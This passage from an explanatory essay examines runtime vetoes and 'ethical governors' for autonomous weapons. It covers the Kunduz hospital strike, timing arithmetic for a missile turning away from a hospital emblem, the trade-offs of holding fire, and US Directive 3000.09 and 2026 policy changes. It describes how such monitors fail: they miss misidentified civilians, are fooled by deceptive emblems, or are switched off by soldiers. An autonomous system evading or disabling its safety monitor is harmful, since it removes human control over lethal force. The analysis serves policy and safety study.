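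The bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 is good evidence for this proposal. An American gunship killed 42 people at the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières. US military investigators found that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but that the crew had taken off without the list and believed they were attacking a different building. Shortly before they fired, they gave their headquarters coordinates that matched the hospital's, and nobody there noticed. A program that compared the coordinates with the list would have raised the alarm at once, but one that looked for an emblem might not have, because the attack took place at night.

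On a missile already in flight, a veto also has to come in time. Suppose a missile flies at 250 m/s and must land at least 300 metres to one side of a hospital. If it accelerates sideways at a constant rate from a distance R, the acceleration it needs is

a = 2 × 300 × 250² / R²

Suppose also that the emblem is 2 metres wide and that each pixel of the missile's camera covers 10 centimetres at a distance of 1 kilometre.

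| Distance to hospital | Time left | Width of emblem in the image | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 16 s | 5 pixels | 0.2 g |
| 2 km | 8 s | 10 pixels | 1 g |
| 1 km | 4 s | 20 pixels | 4 g |
| 500 m | 2 s | 40 pixels | 15 g |

As the missile approaches, the emblem becomes easier to recognise but harder to avoid, which is the same problem as with the car and the wall. If the missile can turn at no more than 4 g, the software has to recognise the emblem while it is at most about 20 pixels wide in the image, or the missile can't turn away in time. The missile also needs somewhere harmless to land, which someone should find before launch.

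The narrow veto suits runtime assurance much better than the full governor does. Its rules leave little to interpret, it can use lists as well as cameras, and it does not have to decide who is a combatant. But it would protect only a minority of the people at risk, because most civilians do not wear an emblem or live at a listed address. It could also make operators less careful if they took the absence of a veto to mean that a target was lawful. Training can discourage this, as can a display that reads "no listed site found" instead of "clear to fire".

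### When holding fire does harm

Holding fire is nearly always safer for the civilians near a target. This fallback is the best feature of Arkin's design, and the F-16's system has none as simple. A robot on its own can also wait under threat, because if it is destroyed, only a machine is lost.

The position changes when the weapon is defending someone. Let p be the probability that the target is a civilian, C the harm done by killing a civilian, and S the harm to the defended troops if the target is an attacker and the weapon holds fire. On expected harm alone, holding fire is better when

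p > S / (S + C)

If nobody needs defending, S is zero and any doubt is a reason to hold fire. If S is a ninth of C, the weapon should hold fire when p is above 10 per cent, and if S equals C, only when p is above 50 per cent. The law does not allow commanders to trade lives by this formula, and its presumption of civilian status is meant to prevent this. But the formula shows why a single threshold, fixed before the mission, will not suit a lone drone and a convoy escort equally well.

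Air defence is the extreme case. Cummings notes that even an attentive person takes about half a second to react, which is why systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome can launch interceptors automatically. If a veto wrongly stops an interceptor, the rocket lands on the people below. Identification is easier here because radar can measure a rocket's speed and path, and a rocket has no legal status to judge. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen.

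### Who pays for a wrong veto

An F-16 pilot has a strong reason to leave the ground collision system on, because it may save his life. A soldier has less reason to leave an ethical governor on. He and his comrades bear the risk if it wrongly blocks a shot, while most of the benefit of rightly blocking one goes to civilians, who have no say in whether it stays on.

Pilots abandoned warning systems meant to protect them, so soldiers are unlikely to be more patient with one that protects strangers. Commanders do have reasons to keep it, since killing civilians can be a crime and can turn a population or an ally against them. But a lost target is obvious immediately, while those consequences usually come later and fall on other people.

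This favours vetoes that are rare and easy to explain. A soldier can check for himself that a building is on the no-strike list. But if the software reports only that a man's probability of being a combatant is 0.88 and the threshold is 0.90, the soldier may reasonably trust what he sees instead. Requiring two people to approve an override, as Arkin's design does, makes a single veto harder to ignore, but it does not stop a commander from deploying the weapon without the software.

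### What US policy requires

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must leave the people in charge of a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

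The directive has its own version of a safety limit. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. This fallback is much like the governor's, but it adds the option of asking a person. If the enemy jams the radio link, the weapon can only terminate the engagement.

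A conventional runtime monitor could enforce the limits on time and area using a clock and a satellite receiver. The commander makes the legal judgement in advance, for example that everything in a certain patch of desert is military, and the monitor keeps the weapon inside the patch. But that judgement is only valid for a limited time. If the nearest civilian road is 6 kilometres away, a car travelling at 60 km/h could reach the patch in six minutes. After that, the weapon might still be within its limits when the patch is no longer entirely military. The "other constraints" are harder to monitor, because a weapon that has misidentified a civilian cannot detect that it should stop.

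Unlike the ground below an aircraft, an enemy can deliberately deceive, for example by dressing fighters as civilians or painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. The directive therefore requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt.

Weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and they select only "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. The exempt weapons therefore do not have to identify combatants, and they are also the ones for which holding fire is most dangerous.

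Other weapons need a new review if their algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. A Simplex proof is supposed to hold through any change to the primary controller, but the directive makes no general exception for such changes. This is sensible for a weapon whose monitor depends on learned recognition.

This policy may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and complained that different groups still use "autonomous weapon" to mean different things. Human Rights Watch, which has long opposed such weapons, contends in *US Military's Dangerous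 Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That summer, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still treated the requirement as established policy, though one without a clear definition.

The Senate committee's bill would define it more closely. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The records could matter as much as the fail-safe, because without them nobody could tell how often a monitor had been wrong.

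Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles that, according to NDTV, describe future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.
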